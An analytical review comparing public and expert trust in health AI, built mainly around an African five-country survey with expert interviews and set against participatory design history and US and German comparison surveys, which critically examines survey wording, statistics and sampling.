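# Public Optimism and Expert Caution about AI in Health, and What the Gap Means for Participatory Design

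## What is being compared: lay users, experts, trust, benefit and risk

Health AI is software that uses machine learning for health tasks, such as reading scans, supporting clinicians' decisions or answering patients' questions. Machine learning software derives its rules from large numbers of examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. As health AI has spread, researchers have asked patients, the wider public and professionals what they think of it. The public trusts health AI more than experts do in some studies and less in others.

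*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study of opinion in African countries, found the public more accepting of AI in health on the whole than the experts. When the researchers showed 672 members of the public a chatbot's reply to someone describing symptoms, 61% called the reply fully accurate. A young Ghanaian doctor, considering an AI diagnostic tool from another country, wrote "I would be cautious in my use of the tool" and ruled it out for critical cases. But the doctor and the public were judging different tools, and the researchers had told the doctor about three weaknesses, including that the tool performed worse for African Americans. Readers need to know who is answering, what they are rating and how the researchers put the question before concluding that experts and the public disagree.

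### Lay users and three kinds of expert

Lay users, or the general population, are people who answer as patients or possible users and have no professional knowledge of medicine or AI. This group is mixed. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care* (Nascimento, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of public opinion from 2022 to 2024. Nine sampled patients and seven sampled students, two groups with different stakes in a diagnosis.

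"Expert" covers at least three professions. AI researchers know how developers train and test a model, and how it can fail on data unlike its training data, but most have never treated a patient. Clinicians know the consequences of a missed diagnosis and may be held responsible for one, but many are lay people in machine learning. Public-health and policy specialists consider whom a tool reaches across a whole population, who pays for it and who owns the data. The 50 experts whom Asiedu and colleagues interviewed included 12 AI specialists, 12 doctors, 7 public-health specialists and 19 people from other parts of digital health.

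The average rating for "the experts" depends on the mix of professions among them. Suppose AI researchers gave a tool 4 out of 5 and clinicians gave it 2. A panel with three AI researchers for every clinician would average 3.5, and a panel with the proportions reversed would average 2.5, even though each profession's rating stayed the same. Some people could also be classed as either experts or users. A community health worker, for example, is a local person with basic medical training who gives care or advice where clinicians are few. Asiedu and colleagues counted one from Kenya among their experts, but another study could reasonably count the same person as a user.

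### Trust, benefit and risk

Nascimento and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as the intention to accept risk and vulnerability because one expects the other party to be competent, responsible and considerate of one's interests. A patient who stays at home on a chatbot's advice trusts it in this sense, since she accepts the risk of harm if the advice is wrong. An older, widely cited definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude, the sense that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. By this definition, she can trust the chatbot and still go to the clinic. A questionnaire captures people's attitudes more easily than their actions, and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of how lay users respond when they learn a model's limits, notes that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate.

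Trustworthiness consists of qualities of the system, such as competence and reliability, whereas trust is a state of the user. Distrust involves the belief that the other party will act against one's interests, so it is more than a low level of trust. Researchers often blur these terms. Only 20 of the 41 studies in the review by Nascimento and colleagues defined trust. Most of the studies measured trust in the algorithm, while others measured trust in a chatbot's interface, the professionals who use the tool or the organisations behind it. Two surveys that each report a percentage for "trust in health AI" may therefore have measured different things.

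Perceived benefit is the good a person expects from a tool, and perceived risk is the harm they expect, considering both its likelihood and its severity. A person can rate both high, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. In the survey by Asiedu and colleagues, about 98% of the public saw benefits in health AI for people in their country, and 89% had some concern about it. Because these figures add up to 187%, at least 87% must have held both views. That overlap includes people with only slight concern. The 64% who expected high benefits and the 47% who were at least moderately concerned could overlap by as little as 11% of the public. Nascimento and colleagues cite one study in which trust was more closely associated with perceived risk than with perceived benefit, so a group can see great promise in a tool and still be slow to rely on it.

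### What a gap can mean

A perception gap is a difference between two groups in trust, perceived benefit or perceived risk. Researchers apply this idea to three different findings.

One kind of gap is a difference in average ratings, such as when the public gives a tool 4 out of 5 and clinicians give it 3. To establish this, researchers need to ask both groups the same question about the same tool.

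Another kind of gap is a difference in concerns. Patients and doctors could both average 3.5 while the patients worry about their privacy and the doctors about missed cancers. An average hides this difference, and only questions about reasons reveal it.

The remaining kind of difference is in accuracy, or how well each group's opinion matches what the tool can do. The 61% who called the chatbot's reply fully accurate may have been right or wrong. Asiedu and colleagues warn that the ratings do not indicate how accurate the reply was. Patients may be too fond of a bad tool, but doctors may also be too suspicious of a good one, so researchers cannot simply treat expert opinion as correct. They need an independent record of when the tool is right.

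Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the tool is for the person using it. Imagine a chatbot that gives sound advice on 95 of every 100 questions about minor illnesses, but on only 60 of every 100 about whether two medicines are safe together. A user with calibrated trust follows its advice about a cold and takes the question about medicines to a pharmacist. Someone who follows it on both shows overtrust and risks harm. Someone who ignores it on both shows undertrust, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) counts the lost benefits of a reliable system as a harm too. A user who rates their trust in the chatbot at 7 out of 10 for everything would look sensible in a survey, but would trust it too little about minor illnesses and too much about medicines.

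How much a person should trust an AI tool depends on how accurate it is for them. A performance disparity is a difference in how accurately a tool works for different groups of people. If a chatbot were right 95 times in 100 in English and 60 times in 100 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, English speakers should trust it more than Twi speakers, and this gap in trust would not mean that either group was mistaken.

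The cause of trust also matters. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws on research on industrial automation for the condition that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A patient who trusts a chatbot because it carries a hospital's logo would keep trusting it if it got worse. Researchers usually test whether trust is warranted by varying a tool's reliability and observing whether people's reliance on it changes.

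### What surveys and interviews elicit

In a rating-scale survey, everyone answers the same questions, worded the same way, by choosing from a fixed set of answers, often five points from something like "not at all likely" to "extremely likely". Researchers turn the answers into percentages or averages and test whether groups differ by more than chance would produce. The survey by Asiedu and colleagues took about 30 minutes online, and the survey company removed people who answered too quickly or ticked the same column throughout. This format works well for collecting quick overall judgements from many people and comparing groups, but it reveals much less about their reasons. A respondent who ticks "moderately concerned" may be thinking of a data leak, a lost job or a wrong diagnosis, and a worry that the researchers did not foresee may go unrecorded unless they add open questions, as Asiedu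 and colleagues did. Most of what is known about public opinion of health AI has this form, since 33 of the 41 studies that Nascimento and colleagues reviewed were purely quantitative.

An in-depth interview is a long conversation with one person, in which the interviewer works from a list of topics but can ask follow-up questions. Asiedu and colleagues interviewed each expert for 90 to 120 minutes, then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. Interviews bring out reasons, past experience and conditions ("I would use it for routine cases"), and they give a person far more chances to voice a doubt than a half-hour tick-box survey. The choice of topics also influences the answers. The interviewers raised historical bias, stereotypes and colonialism, which makes experts more likely to discuss data colonialism, the charge that outside organisations repeat colonial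 patterns by extracting a population's data for their own gain. The public survey also raised colonialism, though in less depth. Themes are hard to convert into percentages, so when the public fills in scales and the experts talk, a difference between them may come from the groups or from the methods.

### Participatory design and research

Participatory design, or co-design, gives future users and other affected people a share in decisions about the product. This goes further than a survey or an interview, because whoever runs those can ignore the answers. In participatory research, the people affected help to choose a study's questions, gather its data or interpret its results.

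Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace the design tradition to Norway in the early 1970s, where computer professionals worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union. One of them, Kristen Nygaard, helped the union win a national agreement on its right to take part in decisions about new workplace technology. Later in the decade, a Swedish project called DEMOS worked with employees at a locomotive repair shop who objected to the time that management's new computer planning system allowed for each task. After working through the problem with the researchers, the workers concluded that the underlying problem was that the system was designed on the assumption that only management should plan the work. Their union then did its own study of production and used the results in bargaining.

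The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, designed new tools with newspaper graphic workers. The team found that specifications drawn from interviews worked badly. Much of a skilled job is tacit, and a worker may know that a page looks right without being able to explain why. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues describe instead building wooden computer mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus, so that the workers could act out the job before the software existed. They wrote in 2000 that the unions had learned what to demand of the new technology, but that the work itself had not become much more rewarding at the time, and that the researchers had later become "more of designers than of politicians".

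*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critique of participation in public-sector AI, argues that the union made these projects work because its power did not depend on the employer. Much of that backing disappeared when North American software designers took up the methods. Patients whom a hospital or technology company invites to a workshop seldom have comparable backing.

Health research has its own participatory tradition, community-based participatory research. James and Schmitt (2026), in *Reintroducing community health psychology*, trace it to psychologist Kurt Lewin's "action research" and to a more radical Latin American line that grew out of educator Paulo Freire's work. Barbara Israel and colleagues set out the principles for public health in a 1998 review, which the University of California's *Introduction to Community-Based Research* (UC ANR) summarises. They distinguish research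 *in* a community, which treats it as a location, from research *with* a community, whose members influence every phase from defining the problem to applying the results. Full versions are rare, at least in psychology. James and Schmitt searched 14,084 articles in ten health psychology journals and found 30 that used such methods. Those articles included, on average, fewer than three of the nine elements they looked for.

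The standard way to grade participation comes from American city politics. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for urban renewal and poverty to describe eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens hold over the outcome:

- **Non-participation:** manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation. People hear about the plan, give opinions or sit on advisory committees, but officials keep the right to decide.
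- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control, which run from negotiating with officials to full managerial authority.

For a hospital chatbot, a poster announcing it would count as informing, and a patient questionnaire would count as consultation. The arrangement would be a partnership if the hospital had to negotiate the chatbot's design with patients.

Arnstein put attitude surveys on the consultation rung and thought them poor evidence when used alone. Many surveys had reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. The same doubt applies to any survey in which people rate a health chatbot without being told the alternatives. Consultation can still change a decision.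 In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification because neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Designers' labels for participation are also inexact. In *User-centered design and related participatory approaches in digital health innovations*, Otukpa, Ziraba and colleagues (2026) distinguish user-centred design, in which users supply requirements and test the product, from co-creation, in which users hold decision-making authority, but they note that authors often use such terms interchangeably. The decisions participants could make are therefore a better guide to their influence than the name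 of the method.

### Low-resource settings

A low-resource setting is a place where clinicians, equipment, records, connectivity or money for care are scarce. People often use the phrase to mean "poor country", which is misleading. *Unravelling 'low-resource settings'*, by van Zyl, Badenhorst and colleagues, examined 48 articles on rehabilitation that used the term, and eight of them described places in a high-income country. Besides a lack of money, it found shortages of staff, infrastructure, knowledge and social support, as well as long distances to care. A clinic in a poor district of the United States may lack more of these resources than a well-equipped private hospital in Nairobi.

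Such shortages can affect how well a tool works, as well as how many people can get it. Asiedu and colleagues described to clinicians a tool that needed patients' past health records to perform at its best. Four of the clinicians said this limitation would matter most to them, because many clinics still keep records on paper. A tool like that may deserve less trust in such a clinic than in the hospital where its makers tested it.

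## The five-country African survey and its interviews with experts

*Nteasee* provides the clearest evidence that the public can trust health AI more than experts do. Asiedu and colleagues, a team of current and former Google employees, published it in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa and interviewed 50 experts from 17 countries. They found the public mostly optimistic and the experts both optimistic and cautious.

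### Earlier work by the same researchers

Many of the survey's questions come from an earlier literature review. In *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023) considered which differences between people a developer should check before using a health model in Africa. Standard tests of algorithmic fairness were developed around American anti-discrimination law, and their categories fit Africa poorly. Most Africans identify by nationality or ethnicity rather than race, and the continent has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and 2,000 languages. A model that works equally well for Black and white Americans could still work better for some groups than others within one African country. The researchers proposed checking for differences within countries, such as language, ethnicity, schooling and skin tone, and for differences between Africa and the West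 in colonial history, national income and country of origin.

The researchers connect colonial history to the accuracy of medical tools through money and data. Colonial rule left structural problems that help keep national incomes low. Governments with little money fund little research on health AI, so the research follows the priorities of outside funders. Hospitals have few scanners and electronic records, so developers' data sets contain few African patients, and the resulting models may work worse for them. Each step is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much each one contributes to any tool's error.

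In October 2024, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues extended the review in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* and added evidence about opinion, drawn from interviews with 30 experts and the same 672 survey responses used in *Nteasee*. Because both papers analyse one survey, their agreement does not count as replication.

### Who took part

A survey company, GutCheck, collected the public's answers online between 14 and 21 November 2023. It recruited 169 people in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa and 125 in each of the other three countries. To get well-informed answers, the researchers required respondents to be at least 18, to have finished secondary school, to read complex technical English very well and to know something about AI. The sample was young and educated, with 87% under 40 and about 70% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

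Some of these respondents may not have been lay people. Asiedu and colleagues describe 11% as regular users of AI and another 43% as people who had read a lot about it and tried it. Those descriptions come from the screening question, but the percentages seem to come from a later five-point scale, because 2% chose "not at all familiar" and the screening question had already excluded such people. The top answer on the later scale was for experts who actively develop AI, and the next was for beginner practitioners and people who had taken a class or used AI for a project. If the percentages do come from that scale, more than half of the "general population" claimed some training or practical experience. The questionnaire also covered employment status but not occupation, so a nurse or a programmer could have answered as a member of the public.

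The researchers recruited experts between October 2023 and January 2024 through their own networks, AI groups and social media. From 445 volunteers they chose 50 in five rounds, favouring long experience, work focused on Africa and residence there, while keeping a balance of professions. Twenty of the 50 had more than ten years of relevant experience, and eight had only one or two. None said they worked in AI safety or responsible AI, so the caution in the interviews does not come from people whose job is to look for harms. Still, people who volunteer for a long interview about AI and health equity probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

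Most of the experts lived outside the five survey countries, 17 of them elsewhere in Africa and 11 outside the continent, in countries such as the United States and Germany. Twenty-two lived in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and none lived in Rwanda. A difference between the experts and the public could therefore partly reflect where they live.

### What the public answered

The researchers asked separately how likely respondents were to trust a diagnosis that used "artificial intelligence" and a health intervention that used "machine learning". Between 74% and 78% said they would be likely or extremely likely to do so, and 72% expected AI to be a force for health empowerment in their country.

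Two-thirds (66%) of the same respondents thought AI was likely to empower high-income countries at the expense of sub-Saharan Africa, and 45% saw at least a possible connection between AI and colonialism. Since 74% trusted an AI-assisted diagnosis, and 74% and 66% add up to 140%, at least 40% must have held both views. The two are compatible, since a patient can trust a drug and still resent the company that sells it.

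The figures for benefit and concern need more care because of how the researchers worded the questions. The 98% who saw benefits combines the 64% of respondents who expected high benefits and the 34% who expected some. An introductory screen mentioned health, but the question was about the benefits of AI "for societies and people in your country", so someone thinking of farmers or shopkeepers could have given the same answer as someone thinking of hospitals. In their comments, respondents most often said that AI makes tasks faster and easier.

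The concern scale combined worry with a judgement about benefits, so it is better evidence of how people weighed benefits against harms than of how worried they were. Choosing "not at all concerned" meant agreeing that AI in health has only benefits, and choosing "slightly concerned" meant agreeing that it has more benefits than harms. Respondents who thought the benefits clearly larger but could imagine any harm therefore had to choose "slightly concerned". The headline figure of 89% concerned includes the 42% who chose that answer. The other 47% ranged from people who thought the benefits might balance the harms to people who expected definite harms and no benefits. The scale had no option for someone who expected large benefits but was still very worried about privacy.

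Respondents who explained their concerns wrote mainly about job losses and how little most Africans know about AI. One Nigerian in their thirties thought this lack of knowledge would "greatly affect the use of AI" in the country. These worries are about society, and a person could hold them strongly and still trust an AI diagnosis of their own illness.

The researchers also described an imaginary tool called Kasa, which would give automated health advice. After respondents had rated how likely they were to use it, the researchers asked how they would react if it were less accurate for certain groups of people. In the published summary, 33% would still use it, 35% might and 31% would not. But the researchers had actually asked whether the news "would change your answer", with the options "no", "yes" and "maybe". Someone who had never wanted to use Kasa would naturally answer "no" and would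 be counted as still willing to use it. The question also didn't specify whether the respondent belonged to a group for which Kasa worked badly. The split suggests that about two-thirds of the public would at least reconsider after hearing that Kasa worked less well for some groups, but it does not establish that the other third would accept this.

### One reply from a chatbot

Respondents then read a conversation between a chatbot and someone who had been ill for three days with a headache, fever, night sweats, vomiting and no appetite. The researchers asked them to imagine they were the patient and could not easily get a medical check-up. The chatbot's reply, which came from a real language model, urged the patient to see a doctor as soon as possible. It listed infections (such as flu and pneumonia), food poisoning, side effects of medicines, autoimmune disease and cancer as possible causes,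 and recommended rest, fluids and over-the-counter medicines in the meantime.

Most respondents (61%) called the reply fully accurate, but only 48% thought it fully answered the question, and a third found it too long. 79% believed their diagnosis was on the list. The list omitted malaria, which often causes these symptoms and is common in four of the five countries. A respondent might have counted malaria under "infection", and the advice to see a doctor quickly was sound for malaria too. Even so, the omission shows that a reply can seem complete to a reader while leaving out one of the most likely local diagnoses.

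The researchers next added that the patient lived in a village in the respondent's own country. The chatbot listed the same diseases but now mentioned government clinics, village elders and neighbours who might lend money or help with transport. This extra information was helpful to 54% of respondents and somewhat helpful to 38%. When the patient also said that she was a Muslim woman, the chatbot added a suggestion to seek spiritual guidance from an imam. Support for this addition was a little lower, with 45% finding it very helpful and 16% not helpful. Neither reply used local patterns of disease, which is where knowing the patient's location could have improved the medical content.

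Seeing a doctor, nurse or other health worker was the most popular next step in every version, at 23% to 35%. Only 5% to 8% chose to look for information elsewhere, which Asiedu and colleagues take as a sign of high trust in the chatbot. This is weak evidence of trust, because someone who distrusted the chatbot completely might also go to a doctor. Respondents could also tick several steps, and the question in later versions was which "recommended tasks" they would do, which steered them towards the chatbot's suggestions.

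### A company from abroad or from home

The survey also contained a randomised experiment. Respondents read that the chatbot's makers needed more data from people in their country. For 335 respondents, chosen at random, the company was HealthMax International, based in the United States. For the other 337, it was HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country. The terms were the same in both versions. The company promised to make the information public, but it would keep some ownership rights and might sell the data or pass it to third parties such as health insurers. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference in average opinion too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the company's name and location.

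Respondents rated the project on four possible benefits and four possible harms. They rated both companies favorably, but gave the local one positive ratings about five percentage points more often on average. Among the harms, the largest difference was in privacy, where 56% rated concerns high or very high for the American company and 46% did for the local one. The researchers found no significant difference on data colonialism, exploitation or other negative outcomes.

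The privacy result is less secure than it looks. Asiedu and colleagues report the percentages without a margin of error, so the calculation that follows is not theirs. With about 336 people in each arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 336 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 336) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 points, in each direction, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 17.5 points. Taken alone, the result is statistically significant, because if the label made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 100 such experiments.

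However, respondents rated eight outcomes. If the label affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% test by chance would be about one in three. The Bonferroni correction, a common way to account for this, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.625%. The privacy result has a p-value of about 0.95%, so it narrowly misses this threshold, although it might pass if calculated from the exact counts instead of the rounded percentages published. A local label probably reduced worry about privacy, but the size of the reduction is still uncertain.

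The arms also differed by chance in their mix of countries. South Africans made up 22% of the people who read about the American company and 16% of those who read about the local one. Even if South Africans were 20 points more worried about privacy than everyone else, this imbalance would account for only about one point of the ten-point difference in the main result.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of four or five points on any single rating, so labeling the company as foreign may have had small effects on fears of exploitation or data colonialism. Still, people who read that a foreign company might sell their data were not detectably more likely to call the project colonial than people who read the same about a domestic company, though many of the interviewed experts would have expected them to be.

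Respondents could not tell from the label how the company would protect their data, because the terms were the same. They could reasonably be more comfortable with the local company if domestic firms were easier to hold to account, but the scenario did not mention this. The Star's *The test African health AI keeps failing* (2026), a Kenyan opinion article, warns that health tools with African names and testimonials can still fail African patients. It contrasts them with speech software that Intron Health, a company founded by a Nigerian physician, trained on recordings from contributors in 29 African countries. Unlike a change of name, those recordings could make the software more accurate for African speakers.

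### What the experts said

Trust was the first of five themes in the expert interviews. Experts attributed mistrust of health AI to marginalisation by richer countries, colonial history, misunderstanding of the technology and a lack of transparency and accountability. A Nigerian doctor in their fifties said that people wonder what hidden aims foreign developers have. A Kenyan community health worker said there would be "no human face to blame" after an AI misdiagnosis. The experts recommended building trust by involving communities early, running pilot studies that demonstrate success and making long-term commitments to the countries concerned.

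Much of what the experts said about mistrust was a prediction about other people. They said that "some patients" would not trust a machine, that people feared for their jobs and that communities might see AI as a continuation of colonialism. The theme of "mistrust" is therefore a poor measure of how far the experts themselves trusted AI. Their remarks are also hard to reconcile with the survey, in which about three-quarters of the public said they would probably trust an AI-assisted diagnosis. Either the experts overestimated public mistrust or they were thinking of people whom the survey excluded, and the study cannot establish which.

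The second theme was opportunity, on which the experts sounded much like the public. They hoped that AI would take over repetitive paperwork, help detect outbreaks, translate medical information and support health workers in places with few doctors. One American machine-learning practitioner described people asking a chatbot whether they could catch HIV from a sister's toothbrush, a question they were afraid to ask anyone else. A Kenyan clinical officer expected AI to reduce misdiagnosis, and a Nigerian doctor thought it could make diagnosis less biased.

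The same person often expressed both hope and caution. A young Kenyan doctor wanted an AI tool to double-check decisions and expected quicker diagnosis to save lives, but also feared that foreign companies would mine Africans' data. A Nigerian public-health researcher called automated paperwork a "game changer" but warned that algorithms trained on incomplete data produce harmful results. Dividing the participants into an optimistic public and pessimistic experts would misrepresent both of them.

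In the third theme, the experts described the health systems where AI would be used. They spoke of patients who pay out of pocket, rural clinics without equipment, women who need their husbands to accompany them to seek care, and sexual minorities who avoid clinics because of stigma. Several thought AI might ease these problems. Others feared that a tool trained on data from people who already get good care would widen the gap in care.

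The fourth theme covered social and ethical safeguards, including regulation, privacy, representative data and the preservation of personal care. Some experts disputed the common claim that Africa lacks health data. They said the data exist, often on paper, but few people can access them in a clean and structured form. The last theme was capacity, meaning local data storage, digital skills and training for health workers. Before the interviews, the experts had also listed good and bad ways to collect data, and the bad ways included token involvement of local researchers.

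Asiedu and colleagues mostly report that "many" or "several" participants made a point in the interviews, but they give counts for the clinicians' written answers about the foreign diagnostic tool. Nine clinicians said the tool's worse performance for African Americans would influence their decision most, because they saw their own patients as demographically and genetically similar. Four chose its dependence on past health records. The clinicians were least worried about the developers' use of images from a different radiology device, because they expected algorithms to cope with such changes. Most would test the tool on their own cases or use it for general purposes. A doctor in Mauritius said clinicians there already treat the output of foreign software as "indicative only".

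These answers show considered, conditional trust, but they do not show that the clinicians had ranked the dangers correctly. Doctors may be more cautious than patients overall and still overlook a source of error. Asiedu and colleagues had warned in their 2023 review that differences in the quality of imaging equipment make models from rich countries work poorly in Africa, yet this limitation concerned the clinicians least. African Americans are also an imperfect stand-in for African patients because Africa is so genetically diverse.

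### Whether the two sets of answers are comparable

Asiedu and colleagues compare the public's high trust with the experts' concerns and describe "critical gaps" between them. But the two groups answered different questions, the public in a survey and the experts in interviews.

| Subject | The public | The experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Five-point scales about an AI-assisted diagnosis, early in the survey | Open discussion, then a 1–10 rating of a chatbot in a Ugandan hospital |
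| Unequal accuracy | Whether AI would work better, worse or the same *for them* | How likely AI was to work differently *for groups in Africa* |
| A particular tool | A chatbot's reply to a person with a fever | For clinicians, a foreign diagnostic tool with three stated limitations |
| Colonialism | One direct question about a connection, with three possible answers | Four open questions, with follow-ups |

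The order of the questions may have affected the answers on trust. The public rated AI-assisted diagnosis before reading anything about bias or colonialism, while the experts discussed the chatbot only after a long conversation about health inequities, colonial history, stereotypes and unfair algorithms. A similar conversation might have lowered the public's trust too. Asiedu and colleagues do not report the experts' ratings from 1 to 10, which readers could at least have set beside the public's.

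The experts and the public may not disagree about unequal accuracy. About 71% of the experts thought that all the listed characteristics were likely to make AI perform differently for groups in Africa, while most of the public expected it to perform the same for themselves as for others. Suppose that a tool is right 90% of the time for people who read English well and 60% of the time for everyone else. An expert would correctly report a large disparity, and a survey respondent, who had to read English well to take part, could correctly expect to be among those for whom it works. Indeed, 32% of respondents said that their literacy and education would make AI work better for them. Both groups also put literacy first among the characteristics that would affect performance. The researchers asked the public which other groups AI might treat differently, but the question was open-ended, so there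 is no percentage to compare with the experts' 71%.

The comparison between experts and the public comes closest to being fair on the subject of colonialism, but the size of the gap depends on whether "maybe" answers count. Asiedu and colleagues report that experts generally considered colonial history relevant to AI in Africa, while most of the public saw no direct link. Of 28 experts whose answers the team classified, 16 said yes, two said maybe and ten said no. Among the public, 9% saw a definite connection, 36% a possible one and 55% none. The gap is 48 points (57% against 9%) if only definite answers count, and 19 points (64% against 45%) if possible connections are included. More than a third of these experts agreed with the majority of the public. One Ethiopian participant reasoned that the question hardly applied to a country that had never been a colony.

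The public in this sample expressed high trust in health AI, while the experts raised more dangers and explained them in greater depth. The study documents this difference in concerns well. The two groups may also differ in average trust, but the study does not establish this because the researchers did not publish ratings of the same tool by both groups.

### How far the numbers reach

Asiedu and colleagues state a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points for each country and 3 to 4 for the whole sample. For a percentage near 50, the usual 95% margin is 0.98/√n, where n is the number of respondents. This gives 3.8 points for all 672 people and 7.5 for the 169 Nigerians, both within the stated ranges. But it gives 8.8 for the 125 respondents in each of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, and 8.7 for the 128 South Africans. The stated margin is therefore slightly too small for four of the five countries,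 which matters when comparing countries.

A larger problem is that these formulas assume a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. An online survey company recruits people it can reach who agree to take part. If they differ from everyone else, adding more of them does not bring the result closer to the national figure. Suppose 30% of a country's adults could meet the survey's conditions, and 76% of them would trust an AI diagnosis. If only 50% of the remaining adults would trust one, the true national figure would be about 58%, which is 18 points lower and well outside a 4-point margin of error. The combined percentages also give Rwanda, with about 14 million people, three-quarters of the weight of Nigeria, which has more than 200 million.

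The researchers acknowledge that their conditions limit how widely the findings apply, and they recommend spoken interviews in local languages. They left out many of the people with the most at stake: people with little schooling, people who speak only an African language and people in villages without a reliable connection. Experts named literacy, language and rural location among the characteristics most likely to affect a tool's performance. The survey therefore measured trust mainly among people for whom the tools are more likely to work well. Their optimism may be justified for themselves, but it is little evidence of whether the excluded groups would or should trust the tools.

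Google funded the study, and the authors may own its stock. The company develops AI for health and would benefit from evidence that Africans welcome it. But the researchers gave much space to experts who accused foreign companies of extracting data. They also published the full questionnaire and interview guide, so outsiders can check the wording of each question. The funding is more a reason to check the interpretations, such as the claim that respondents' next steps showed high trust in the chatbot, than to doubt the percentages.

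The survey answers were also three years old by December 2026, which is a long time in this field. Asiedu and colleagues first posted the study in September 2024 and revised it in May 2025, but the public answered in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents judged a reply from a language model of that period, and many had little experience of relying on such tools. More experience since then could have raised or lowered their trust.

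### The call for participatory research

Asiedu and colleagues close with recommendations for developers, researchers and policymakers. They want more local participatory research, local data centres, locally made data sets and tools, better data collection, and more education about AI's opportunities and unfairness. They write that a participatory approach can "help bridge the gap between expert concerns and general population optimism".

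The researchers recommend participation but did not test it. They did not involve members of the public in designing a tool or measure anyone's trust before and after such work. In Arnstein's terms, their survey was consultation. The support for participation comes mainly from the experts, many of whom said that communities should help define problems and shape solutions. But the interviewers had asked them how communities could "drive the design and deployment" of AI, a question that assumes communities should do so. The researchers did not ask the public a comparable question. The closest survey question was whether people would contribute their data to HealthMax, which would make them sources of data without giving them a say over the product.

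The results also do not show which way opinion would move if the gap closed. Members of the public who worked with developers might trust a tool less after learning where it fails, while experts might become more favourable after learning that patients value a chatbot for questions they are ashamed to ask. Either change would narrow the gap, but researchers would need to compare trust with the tool's accuracy to know whether it had become better calibrated. They could test the effect of co-design directly by measuring both groups' trust in the same tool before and after a project, and comparing the change with that in similar groups who had not taken part.

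## Surveys that question experts and the public in the same study

Asiedu and colleagues gave the public a questionnaire and the experts a long interview, which makes their answers hard to compare. Researchers in the United States and Germany have put the same questions to both groups. On most questions about benefits, their experts are more favourable than the public, the reverse of the African finding. But the gap shrinks or reverses on questions about particular harms, and clinicians do not always answer like AI researchers.

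### AI researchers and the American public

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, ran one of the most careful comparisons. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly every American adult had a chance of selection. The experts lived in the United States and had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of those conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group includes more than the people who build models. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the profession, so the expert results represent only the people who replied.

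The researchers asked what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years, and 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected a very or somewhat positive one. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Of the ten areas in the survey, the public was most hopeful about medical care, but the gap with the experts was still 40 points. The question was about perceived benefit over two decades, so someone could expect AI to improve American medicine by the 2040s and still not want it to read their own scan now.

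Much of the public is undecided about AI rather than opposed to it. People who expect harm account for only about half of the 39-point gap over AI's effect on the country as a whole. The public was 20 points more likely than the experts to predict a negative effect (35% against 15%), 10 points more likely to expect good and bad in equal measure, and 10 points more likely to be unsure.

The experts' views also differed by gender, with 63% of the men expecting a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. These figures and the overall 56% imply that only about a quarter of the experts were women. A sample with as many women as men would have produced about 50%, still far above the public's 17%, so the choice of conferences evidently raised the experts' figure by several points.

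The experts' trust in companies also differed by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies and 59% of the public. A study could therefore have found a gap of 1 point or 20 between experts and the public on this question, depending on whether it recruited experts only from universities or only from private companies.

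The two groups were also close on some specific harms. Experts were slightly more likely than the public to be highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%), and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public worried much more about job losses (56% against 25%) and about people losing touch with one another (57% against 37%). Many of the experts are optimistic about AI in medicine despite doubting its fairness, and they expect large benefits from it while worrying about its errors, as did many of the experts in the African interviews.

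### German ratings of 71 scenarios

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts. The German Research Foundation, a public funder, funded the study. A survey company recruited the public to resemble the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and through authors and speakers at AI conferences. Seventy-seven of the experts lived in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI.

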